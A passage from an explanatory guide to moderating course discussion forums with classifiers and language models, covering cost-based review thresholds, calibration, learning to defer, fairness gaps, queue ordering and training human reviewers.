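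Predicting when instructors would join a discussion was harder. Chandrasekaran, Kan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Instructor Intervention from MOOC Forums*, collected threads from 61 Coursera courses and trained classifiers to predict which threads staff had answered. Their best classifier averaged 46% precision and 79% recall across 14 of the larger courses, but predicting that staff would answer every thread gave a higher F1 in nine of them. Staff replied in about three-quarters of threads in some courses and in none in another. When three experienced teachers judged 13 threads from one course, their agreement was only 0.53 (kappa).

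Software trained on a course's own past removals would learn which posts moderators happened to notice as well as which posts broke the rules. Fresh labels from people who have read the rules take longer to collect but make a much better test.

Candido and Maia (2025), in *Multidimensional Classification of Posts for Online Course Discussion Forum Curation*, combined a locally trained classifier with a general GPT model, using the same Stanford posts. Each model gives a probability for labels such as question, confusion and urgency, and the system multiplies the two. For example, if one model puts the chance that a post is urgent at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, the products are 0.54 for urgent and 0.04 for not urgent. Rescaled so that they add up to 1, they give a combined probability of 0.93 that the post is urgent. The F1 scores, averaged over the labels, were:

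| Tested on | Local classifier | General GPT | Combined | Language model with extra training on course posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same course | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Another course in the same field | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| A different field | 0.67 | No result | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Candido and Maia conclude that combining the models improves on each one alone, but the combination's F1 only matches that of the better model. The drop in performance in a different field is more useful to know about, because a classifier trained on statistics posts may need new labels before it works well in a medical course.

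Their design refers a case to a human tutor when the system's confidence falls below a threshold, with the goal of referring fewer than 2% of cases. The paper doesn't test this step. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. If both had learnt to treat capital letters as a sign of urgency, they would make the same mistake, and the combined score would be more extreme than either model's own. The system would then be less likely to refer the case, even though it is the kind a tutor should review.

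These classifiers are now mostly of historical interest. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that many platforms used, is being retired. Chance and Chang describe platforms turning to language models that apply a written policy. Published tests on course posts lag behind this change, so a course adopting a current model will have to gather much of its own evidence.

### Training a classifier or prompting a language model

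A course can train a classifier on its own labelled posts or put its rules in a language model's prompt. The main differences are practical:

| | Classifier trained on the forum's posts | Language model with the rules in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Hundreds or thousands of posts for training, plus a test set | A test set, and perhaps a few examples for the prompt |
| Cost | Mostly people's time; cheap to run | Quick to set up; a fee per post or a computer that can run the model |
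| Changing a rule | Relabel posts and retrain | Edit the prompt and retest |
| Consistency | Stable until someone retrains it | May change with the prompt's wording or a vendor's update |
| Privacy | Posts can stay on the university's computers | Posts go to a vendor unless the model runs locally |

For a single course, labelling usually costs more than computing. Two people who each label 950 posts at half a minute per post would need about 16 hours between them, not counting meetings. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that a call to a frontier model often costs a few cents. At two cents each, checking 10,000 posts would cost $200. A prompt is also much easier to change if, say, the instructor decides in week three to allow outside study groups.

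Small models that take written rules as input can avoid some of these trade-offs. Chakrabarti and colleagues' model, CoPE, is free to download and runs on a single graphics card, so students' posts can stay on campus. Its F1 score on hate speech was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. On harassment, CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.30, and on self-harm both scored 0.88. These results come from CoPE's developers, who also wrote the policies for those tests. On an outside hate-speech benchmark, the models tied at 0.84. The tests covered only English. Because GPT-4o was already old, they also don't show how CoPE compares with the best current models.

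CoPE's developers also deliberately left out policies that depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many course rules depend on such facts. For example, a model can't determine from a correct solution alone whether the problem counts towards the grade, so the forum would need to supply a list of graded problems.

Prompted models and trained classifiers can both be inconsistent. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that small changes to a prompt can change a model's labels. They also cite evidence that trained classifiers with similar accuracy can disagree about individual posts because of random choices made in training. To check for this, staff can reword the prompt, or retrain the classifier with a different random starting point, and count how many labels change. They should do this on practice posts and save the test set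 for the final version.

Judgements about teaching are still difficult for prompted models. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) compared models' labels for instructional talk with experts' labels and found kappas from 0.38 to 0.58. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.5 with examples in its prompt. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) tested whether six open models could predict when a facilitator would join a discussion. Some predicted far too many interventions and others too few in most settings. A single fine-tuned classifier for both spoken and written discussions did worse than a separate one for each, which is another reason to test on the forum itself.

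For most single courses, a prompted model is the better starting point, because staff can then spend their limited labelling time on testing. A university that runs the same large course every term might eventually collect enough labels to make training worthwhile. In Candido and Maia's results, extra training on course posts raised F1 by only 0.02 over the next best approach.

### When people correct the model's labels

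Staff could save time by having a model label the posts first and asking people to correct the labels. *Semi-Automatic Labeling of Online Course Discussion Posts* (2025) used this approach in repeated rounds on a MOOC dataset, with neural networks proposing the labels. It reports that labelling took less time and that the model improved.

People who see a model's suggested labels may copy its mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and others saw none. People who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall mix of labels. They generally felt more confident but were no faster, although they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions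 were. The models appeared more accurate when the researchers scored them against these assisted labels.

A course that built its test set this way would be testing the software against labels that the software had influenced. The effect may be weaker with trained reviewers and clear rules, because the themes in the experiment were open to interpretation. However, many decisions about personal attacks are also open to interpretation.

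One member of the MIT team labelled 250 new posts without seeing the model's answers, and 89% of the emotion labels matched the model's. After the team compared the two sets and settled the differences, agreement rose to 97%. The team attributes the increase to mistakes by the human labeller. Such mistakes probably explain some of it, but people may also have changed their labels to match the model's once they could see its answers. The 89% figure is safer, but it is less impressive than it sounds because about 85% of the posts in the team's training set were neutral.

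*WhoSaidIt* (2026) reduces the risk by showing annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own. An expert then reviews the disagreements, and in several cases the model had correctly labelled something that people missed. A course could also hide from the expert which label came from the software. The expert should also check some posts where the person and the model agreed, since both can be wrong. Having people correct a model's first labels is more defensible for training data, as long as people label the test set independently.

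### Which students get flagged by mistake

An overall false positive rate of 5% can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose second-language writers wrote 40% of the acceptable posts in the invented course. The software could wrongly flag 8% of their posts and 3% of everyone else's, and the total number of wrongly flagged posts would still be 495.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Classifiers of Educational Forum Posts*, Sha, Rakovic and colleagues looked for gaps like this in 3,703 posts from Monash University. Five of the six classifiers they tested were better at recognising posts about course content when the writer's first language was English. Second-language writers had written more than half of the posts, so a shortage of examples is not the obvious explanation. The researchers measured each gap by comparing performance across all possible thresholds, with 0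 meaning no difference. The average gap was 0.058 for first language and 0.024 for sex.

The researchers then retrained the classifiers on equal numbers of posts from each group. One classifier's language gap fell from 0.069 to 0.012, but the gaps for the two BERT-based models barely changed. Balanced training data is therefore worth trying but doesn't reliably fix the problem. The classifiers are old and judged relevance rather than abuse, so a course needs to repeat the comparison with its own model. An optional survey could ask students about their first language to identify the groups. About 300 acceptable posts from each group would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as 8% wrongly flagged in one group and 3% in the other.

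Recent evidence on dialect comes mostly from outside education. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers when developers train a language model. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. Reward models don't moderate forums, but the result suggests that a language model could acquire a bias during training, before a course gives it any rules.

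Chance and Chang's results for reclaimed slurs bear more directly on moderation. Across the eight systems, agreement with community annotators ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of 0.30. Agreement was lowest for a slur reclaimed within Black communities, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. When the researchers added a sentence to the policy for another system, ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the scores it gave fell for abusive posts as well as reclaimed ones. Course staff who add a similar exception should check that the software still catches real abuse.

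A random sample may contain few quoted slurs or discussions of suicide, so staff should also write some test posts in pairs. Gligorić and colleagues distinguish between attributing words to a source and discussing the words themselves, and the test posts should include both. In one pair, a student might quote propaganda from the week's reading while another uses the same phrase to insult a classmate. In another, a nursing student might ask how to assess suicide risk while another student hints that they are in danger. If the classifier can't tell the posts in a pair apart, the forum should send posts of that kind to a person, whatever their score.

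## Setting thresholds and ordering the review queue

Once staff have tested a classifier, they have to decide what the forum should do with posts at each score. It can publish a post, remove it or send it to a reviewer, and each choice will sometimes be wrong. Staff can set the thresholds by working out how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What publishing, removing and reviewing cost

Let p be the probability that a post is a violation. Publishing the post is a mistake only if it is a violation, so the expected loss is p times the loss from a missed violation. Removing it is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a wrong removal. The expected loss from review is the staff time it takes plus the expected loss from the reviewer's own errors.

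As an invented example, suppose staff give the time for one review a weight of 1, a missed violation a weight of 20 and a wrong removal a weight of 40. If a review takes three minutes, the course would spend up to an hour of staff time to keep one violation off the forum and up to two hours to avoid wrongly removing one post. Staff may find it easier to agree on these hours than on abstract weights.

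If the reviewer never makes mistakes, the expected loss is 20p for publishing a post, 40(1 − p) for removing it and 1 for reviewing it. Reviewing is better than publishing when 20p > 1 (p > 0.05) and better than removing when 40(1 − p) > 1 (p < 0.975), so a perfect reviewer should see every post between 0.05 and 0.975. Without a reviewer, the forum should switch from publishing to removing at about 0.67, where the two expected losses are equal.

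Now suppose the reviewer misses 20% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of acceptable posts. The expected cost of a review becomes:

1 + (0.2 × 20p) + (0.05 × 40(1 − p)) = 3 + 2p

Publishing a post has the same expected loss as sending it to this reviewer when p is about 0.17, and removing it has the same expected loss as review when p is about 0.88. This reviewer should see only posts with p between those two values.

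The band narrows because a fallible reviewer can do more harm than good on posts with p near 0 or 1. If 100 posts have p at 0.1, publishing them all leaves ten violations on the forum, at a cost of 200. A reviewer would catch eight of the ten but would also remove four or five of the 90 acceptable posts, and the total cost, including staff time, would be 320. If 100 posts have p at 0.95, removing them all costs 200, because five are acceptable. Reviewing them costs 490, mostly because the reviewer would put 19 violations back on the forum.

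The same arithmetic covers other situations:

| Situation | Publish below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| Reviewer who misses 20% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of acceptable posts | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Perfect reviewer, but a violation does half its harm before the review | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Perfect reviewer in a busy week, when a review costs 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
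| Perfect reviewer, for a rule where a missed violation costs 200 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The last row is a reason to set a separate threshold for each rule. A threshold that suits swearing would let through far too many scams aimed at students' bank accounts. The third row assumes that posts stay visible while they wait for review, so the case for hiding the riskiest ones is stronger when reviewers are slow. A course that doesn't let software remove personal attacks automatically can still use the upper threshold to decide which posts to hide until someone reads them.

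Researchers who study when software should hand over a decision use much the same calculation. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for consultation to the expected loss from each expert's errors, then sends the case to the expert with the lowest total. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also adds a fixed consultation penalty, but it applies the same error penalty to any mistake by a given expert. A course would usually want two error penalties, because leaving up an insult and deleting a homework question do different kinds of harm.

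### Checking that scores are probabilities

These thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose the software scores 100 posts at 0.98, but only 80 of them are violations. Staff would expect removing them all to cost 80, but it would cost 800. Sending them to the reviewer would cost 460, even allowing for the reviewer's mistakes.

Scores often run high because developers train classifiers on samples with far more violations than a real forum has. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a sample in which half the posts are violations, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a post in that sample is a violation. In a course where only 1% of posts are violations, the same score means odds 99 times lower, which is one to eleven, or a probability of about 0.08. At the costs above, the forum should publish that post without review unless the reviewer is unusually good.

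To check calibration, staff can group labelled posts by score and count the violations in each group. This works reasonably well for the lower threshold but badly for the upper one, because few posts score that high. If 40 posts scored above 0.975 and all 40 were violations, the true share of violations could plausibly be as low as 91%. Staff would need nearly 150 such posts, all violations, to be confident that the share was at least 97.5%, and the invented course has only 100 violations in total. Staff can therefore rarely justify automatic removal using data from a single course, except perhaps for spam that arrives in bulk.

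A classifier's calibration may worsen from one year to the next. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on comments from about 50 news sites. The basic model's chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random ordinary one fell from 97% on Wikipedia to 78% on the news sites. Its uncertainty estimates also became less useful for predicting its mistakes. But its accuracy rose from 92% to 96% because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites, so staff who tracked only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

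A prompted language model may give only a yes or no, but a course could get a rough score by asking several times and counting the yes votes. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a filter for YouTube comments that runs each prediction five times, with the comments in a different order each time, and takes the majority answer. Five yes votes wouldn't mean a probability of 1, since a model can repeat the same mistake five times. Staff would still have to count how many of the posts with five yes votes were violations.

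### Sending the uncertain posts to people

Many systems don't use explicit costs. In *uncertainty-based review*, the software decides the posts it can classify with high confidence, whether as acceptable or unacceptable, and people decide the rest. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (Andersen and Maalej, 2022) measures uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. A post scored 0.5 is as uncertain as possible, while posts scored 0.02 and 0.98 are equally certain.

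To choose the threshold, they plot accuracy against the share of posts that people review, starting with the posts the software is least sure about. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, because the software makes most of its mistakes when it is unsure. They stop where the curve is furthest above the straight line that reviewing posts at random would give. Beyond that point, reviewing another uncertain post improves accuracy less than reviewing a random post would have.

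In a test on 10,000 Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, sending 23.9% of the comments to simulated reviewers raised the best model's F1 score from 94.1% to 99.37%. The version of F1 used in the test equals accuracy, so the number of mistakes fell from about 590 to 63. However, the simulated reviewers always gave the correct label. If real reviewers got 5% of those 2,390 comments wrong, they would add about 120 mistakes, and accuracy would be about 98.2%.

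The stopping point also does not depend on what a reviewer's time is worth. Reviewing 23.9% of the invented course's posts at three minutes each would take about 120 hours, and the curve would give the same stopping point whether the reviewers were paid specialists or volunteers with an hour to spare. A course should use the cost rule to set the limit, and can use the curve to see what that much reviewing would achieve.

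Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing comments to fill a fixed amount of review time. One sent reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the other sent them the comments the model was most uncertain about. The combined system's accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the share of comments reviewed times the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If a model is 95% accurate, people review 5% of comments and the model got 40% of those wrong, the combined accuracy is 97%.

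Reviewing the uncertain comments gave better overall results than reviewing the most toxic-looking ones at every staffing level tested, from 0.1% to 20% of comments reviewed. When reviewers checked a large enough share, the most toxic-looking comments contained more of the model's mistakes, and this happened at a smaller share on the news sites. These reviewers were also simulated and never wrong.

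This result depends on letting the software act on everything that people don't review. In a course where only a person may remove a post, a reviewer who read just the uncertain posts would leave all the obvious violations up. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts in forums like this. That is the better design for most courses, with the high-scoring posts reviewed first.

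### Training the software around its reviewers

Uncertainty-based review selects posts the classifier is unsure about, even if the reviewer is no better at judging them. *Learning to defer* takes the reviewer's strengths into account during training. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the system to minimise the total loss from the classifier's errors on posts it decides and the expert's errors on posts it passes on. If all errors count equally and deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

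Suppose the classifier gives its label a 70% chance of being correct. If the post may be a personal attack and the reviewer judges those correctly 90% of the time, the software should send it to the reviewer. If the question is whether a piece of code gives away a graded answer, and the reviewer teaches history and is right only 60% of the time, the software should use the classifier's label or find a different reviewer.

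To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the classifier's possible outputs. Each training example includes the correct label and the expert's decision. When the expert was wrong, training rewards only the correct label. When the expert was right, it rewards deferring, and an adjustable weight sets how much it also rewards the correct label. Setting that weight to zero lets a small model use its limited capacity on the cases that the expert handles less well. In simulated data with two groups of cases, one of which the expert judged well, the method with a weight of zero was about 6 percentage points more accurate than training the classifier separately and comparing its confidence with the expert's. With the larger weights tested, the two methods were about equally accurate.

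The advantage was much smaller on real text. On a set of 24,783 tweets, the combined system was 92.9% accurate, compared with 92.4% for comparing confidence. That difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The expert in this experiment was simulated and was less accurate on tweets in African-American English.

In the same experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often the system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert simulated to be equally accurate on both groups. When the software deferred to this expert by comparing confidence, the gap rose to 0.449. This could happen if the software passed on low-confidence flags on other tweets, which the expert corrected, but kept its wrong flags on tweets in African-American English because their confidence scores were high.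 Learning to defer didn't reduce the gap significantly. So a course can't assume that adding a fair reviewer will make the system fair, and should compare false positive rates both before and after review.

Learning to defer also needs many reviewer decisions on posts whose correct labels are known independently. Teaching assistants often change every term, so they might leave before the software has learnt their strengths. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes an approach that may cope better with this turnover. It estimates the probability of each label and the reliability of each expert separately, then compares them. In principle, a course could replace one reviewer's estimate with another's without changing the rest of the system. For a single course, though, a written list of who handles which kind of post would probably achieve most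 of the benefit.

### Marking where the software may act alone

In *conditional delegation*, people decide in advance which kinds of posts they trust the software to classify. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* tests a version based on keywords. A moderator searches for a word, reads comments that contain it and checks the model's labels. If the labels look reliable, the moderator adds the word to a list. The model then acts only on comments that contain a listed word and that it classifies as toxic.

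In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers wrote at least ten such rules each. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments, which didn't. On both sites, the rules were more precise than the model alone. On Wikipedia they also beat plain keyword rules, which act on every comment that contains a listed word. On Reddit they were no better than plain keyword rules, because the model was too weak there. Even when it acted only on comments it scored above 0.93, its precision on Reddit was 58%.

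Some crowdworkers also saw a list of the words that most influenced the model. They wrote rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than those of people who saw only the model's labels. The list apparently led people to choose common swear words that Reddit users often used harmlessly.

Delegation rules don't necessarily carry over to a different model. On Wikipedia, a rule based on the word "you" was useful because the model was good at telling attacks from ordinary uses of the word. The much newer model that Yue tested was bad at telling them apart. A course that changes its classifier should test its rules again.

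A course can use features other than keywords to decide which posts to delegate to software. Staff might let software hide posts that score as spam, contain an outside link and come from an account with no earlier posts, but send any post that quotes the week's reading to a person. Instructors can understand and debate rules like these more easily than a threshold of 0.88. However, under the experiment's assumption that nobody acts on comments outside the rules, a cruel remark with no listed word would stay up. A course needs another way to handle those posts, such as ordinary review of any that score above the lower threshold.

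### Confident errors that never reach a person

Each of these methods can hide the software's worst mistakes from reviewers. If a classifier scores a politely worded insult at 0.01, uncertainty-based review will not prioritise it. Learning to defer may also miss it, and the post probably contains none of the keywords. Andersen and Maalej acknowledge that no uncertainty measure can find every mistake a model makes with high confidence. Kivlichan and colleagues expect such mistakes when people reclaim a slur or argue against hateful speech, because the model has learnt to associate certain words with abuse. They tried a training method meant to help with rare violations, which made the models better at distinguishing toxic comments from others on the news sites but made their uncertainty a worse guide to their mistakes.

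Finding these errors by reading is slow. In the invented course, the classifier missed 20 violations among 9,425 unflagged posts. A person reading unflagged posts at random would find about one violation in every 470 posts, which would take about four hours at half a minute per post.

*REM* (Andersen, Zukunft and Maalej, 2021) describes a tool for moderating news forums that partly solves this problem. It marks uncertain comments for review but also lets moderators browse the whole discussion by topic, article or author and correct any label, however confident the software was. A moderator who notices one unpleasant exchange can then look through the rest of the thread. In a simulated test on tweets, reviewing the most uncertain 25% raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable tweets) from 78% to 96%. Matching that with randomly chosen tweets would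 have required reviewing 82% of them. But 83% of the tweets were meant to be blocked, so the test is weak evidence about a course where 1% of posts are violations. It also didn't measure how many of the software's confident errors people found by browsing.

Confident errors can also persist through retraining. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that people review only the posts that the filter sends them. A model retrained on those reviews gets no correction for the insults it confidently let through. Student reports and an audit sample of unflagged posts help, and staff should use both in retraining.

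### When staff can't read every flag

So far we have assumed that every flag worth reviewing could be reviewed. The earlier test produced 575 flags. Reading the thread, deciding and writing to the student might take three minutes per flag, or about 29 hours in total. If the course has only ten hours for this over the whole term, reviewers can handle 200 flags, and 375 will go unread.

Lykouris and Weng criticise standard learning to defer for assuming that a review has a fixed cost and gives an immediate answer. On a real forum, each post added to the queue makes the others wait longer. A forum can allow for this by raising the cost assigned to a review when the queue grows, as in the busy week in the table above, where a cost of 4 shrank the band to between 0.20 and 0.90. It can instead leave the thresholds alone and put the most valuable reviews first.

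The order of the queue greatly affects how many violations reviewers reach in the time they have. If they spent ten hours reviewing 200 flags in the order they arrived, they would reach about 28 of the 80 violations in the full queue. If they reviewed the 200 flags with the highest classifier scores instead, and those contained three-quarters of the violations, they would reach 60 in the same time.

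The best evidence that a poor classifier can still sort a queue comes from Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, in eight languages and four mainly English-tweeting countries. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. None of the widely used classifiers tested had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, prompted with a definition of hate speech, caught much of it but also wrongly flagged many other tweets. Many of these were rude but didn't attack a protected group.

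Yet about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a typical batch of 10,000 tweets, a reviewer who read the 320 with the highest scores would find roughly 14 or 15 of the 29 hateful ones. More than 95% of the tweets on that list would not break the hate speech rule, but hate speech would be about 16 times as common there as in a random sample.

Tonneau and colleagues next simulated a review queue. They ranked tweets by the hate score multiplied by the logarithm of 1 plus the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the ranking. With the number of moderators the company reported, review would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. It would have prevented almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, and noticeably more in English, French and German.

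The simulation used engagement as a proxy for exposure. It assumed that three people read each tweet, which may understate how much the workforce could review. It also assumed that reviewers caught every hateful tweet they read, soon after it was posted, which makes review look more effective. The 24.5% is therefore a rough estimate of what that workforce could have done. In practice, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still on Twitter five months later.

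### Adapting the ranking to a course

Much of this doesn't apply to a course forum. The study covered only hate speech, which might not appear at all in a term's posts, so neither 3.2% nor 24.5% is a sensible target. The simulated moderators also judged 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, without having to read a long thread or explain the decision to a student.

Course discussions differ from Twitter mainly in their audience. On Twitter, two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes, and 11% of them accounted for 80% of the engagement. Ranking by popularity could therefore prevent most of the exposure with relatively few reviews. In a course, classmates may have to read a post whether or not anyone likes it, and an insult in a five-person project group can do serious harm with almost no audience. The Twitter formula would give a post with no engagement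 a priority of zero, however vicious it was.

A course can avoid this by giving every post some weight for its audience. In the example below, the weight is 1 for one expected reader, 2 for ten, 3 for 100 and 4 for 1,000. Priority is the probability of a violation multiplied by its severity and by this weight. The severity scores are invented, and staff should choose their own before the term starts.

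| Flagged post | Probability | Severity | Audience weight | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious investment link under an announcement, 1,000 readers | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 12.0 |
| Possible insult in a project group, ten readers | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Possible answer to a graded problem, 100 readers | 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Swear word in a weekly discussion, 100 readers | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 2.7 |

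If the reviewer sorted these posts by probability alone, the post with the swear word would come first. Threats and hints of self-harm don't belong in this queue, because they need immediate review.

Large platforms also consider how long a review takes. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook simulated its review queues, using a measure of a review's value that can combine predicted views, severity and review time. Dividing by review time gets more done per hour but delays difficult cases. If the insult above took six minutes to judge and the swear word took one, their priorities would become 1.3 and 2.7, and the swear word would move ahead. A course could instead clear the quick cases in batches. Merging duplicates also saves time without delaying difficult cases, since 60 identical scam posts then need only one decision.

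Posts that the forum has already hidden can't harm readers while they wait for review, so delay mainly harms authors who did nothing wrong. Reviewers should start with the hidden posts that are most likely to be acceptable and most urgent for the author. A homework question scored at 0.7 on the night before a deadline should come before an obvious scam scored at 0.99, which is the reverse of the order for visible posts.

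### Keeping low-ranked cases from waiting forever

With any fixed ranking, new high-priority posts can keep pushing older posts down. One of the two remedies in Facebook's simulator is to add points for waiting. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that adds the predicted chance that a case is urgent to a term that grows with time in the queue. When waiting time had more weight, fewer cases missed their deadline, but urgent cases waited longer. If the invented course added two points a day, the post with the swear word would overtake a new investment scam after five days.

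The other remedy is to reserve some reviewer time for lower-ranked work. In one simulation, Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with a 60:40 split between two groups of queues. Strict ranking achieved more when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better when there were enough of them to get past the top group. Items in the top group waited longer under the split.

Neither remedy can make ten hours of staff time cover 29 hours of work. If every flag gained points until somebody read it, the queue would keep growing and serious cases would wait behind old trivial ones. Course staff have to decide which flags to close unread. They might spend eight hours on the 160 highest-ranked flags and two hours on 40 drawn at random from the other 415. Each lower-ranked flag would have about a one in ten chance of being reviewed, and staff would learn whether the ranking had put any serious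 cases too low.

The remaining flags on visible posts could expire after a week. Staff should record them as "not reviewed", because software retrained on them would otherwise treat the posts as approved by a person. Flags on hidden posts shouldn't expire, since the student would lose the post without anyone having read it. The forum should hide only as many posts as reviewers can check, and restore any not reviewed by a fixed deadline, apart from clear scams.

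Even a course with enough reviewer hours in total can have long waits. In one of Makhijani and colleagues' examples, moving a queue to a different team raised the share of reviewers' available time spent on cases from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average wait for a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343, because reviewers had almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. Students' posts also come in bursts. Ten hours of review over a twelve-week term is only 50 minutes a week, and most of that time would be more useful on the evenings before deadlines than at quieter times.

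## Training reviewers and giving them enough to judge

In the threshold calculation, we assumed a reviewer who misses 20% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of acceptable posts. If that reviewer read all 575 flagged posts in the invented course, they would catch 64 of the 80 violations and wrongly remove about 25 acceptable posts. Halving both error rates would catch eight more violations and keep about 12 acceptable posts from being removed, with no change to the software. Better training should help, as should giving reviewers more of the information they need to judge a post.

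### What reviewers need to know

A reviewer has to know the rules well enough to apply them to a post that nobody anticipated, and should read the thread before deciding. Some knowledge of the subject also helps, because someone who has never studied statistics might take "your estimator is biased" as an accusation of prejudice.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much such knowledge can matter. Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which figures counted.

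Reviewers should also record a reason for each decision, naming the rule and the words that broke it, so that a colleague can check the decision without starting again. They also need to recognise cases they shouldn't settle themselves. Volunteer moderators at Open SU handle ordinary insults themselves but must both remove discriminatory posts and report them to association staff. A course reviewer who reads a threat or a hint of self-harm should likewise pass it on at once, without first working out whether the author means it.

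### Training with practice cases

Open SU has one of the more detailed public training programmes. New moderators read the code of conduct and the university's computing rules, work through 18 practice messages and attend a live discussion session. For each message they choose from six responses, which range from leaving it up to deleting it and referring the author for further action. For example, the best answer for a post that calls an idea "hocus-pocus" is to leave it up and remind the author of the rules, but for one that asks "What do you think we are – complete Muppets" it is to delete the post, presumably because it ridicules the other person.

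A course that copies this format should show practice messages in whole threads, because the training rightly tells moderators to consider context but presents each message on its own. It should also include a larger share of acceptable messages. The recommended answer is to remove 14 of the 18 practice messages, whereas only about one in seven automatically flagged posts in the invented course is a violation. Reviewers who practise mostly on violations may come to expect them.

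A course could train its reviewers in five steps:

1. New reviewers read the rules with worked examples, including quotations and heated but acceptable arguments.
2. They each judge 40 old posts alone, with the threads attached, and record the rule, the action and a reason. Most of the posts should be acceptable. At three minutes each, this takes two hours.
3. They compare answers with colleagues and discuss the differences.
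4. They handle real flags for two weeks while an experienced reviewer checks every removal and some of the dismissals, and gives feedback within a day.
5. Every term, all reviewers judge a few new cases, including recent mistakes by the classifier.

Open SU makes its experienced moderators repeat the training because guidance and legislation change, and because they can help newcomers. No trial appears to have tested whether such training makes course moderators more accurate.

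Reviewers should also learn what the software does well and badly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which summarises research on people working with AI, reports that a person and an AI together often do worse than one of the two would alone, but are more likely to do better when people have learnt the strengths and weaknesses of each. A quick demonstration may not be enough. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. But the participants apparently had to notice the early errors themselves, whereas a trainer can point them out and explain them.

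### How automation bias affects reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias can make reviewers discount information that contradicts the software. For example, a reviewer who thinks a post is acceptable might remove it after seeing that the software scored it at 0.9. In the extreme case, nobody checks at all, as when instructors never open flagged exam recordings.

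The safety report's main example is the experiment by Beck and colleagues. 2,784 online workers each checked ten values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the values themselves, and they scored people on the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

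People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The experiment had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On the decisions where the AI was nearly always wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% of the time with them.

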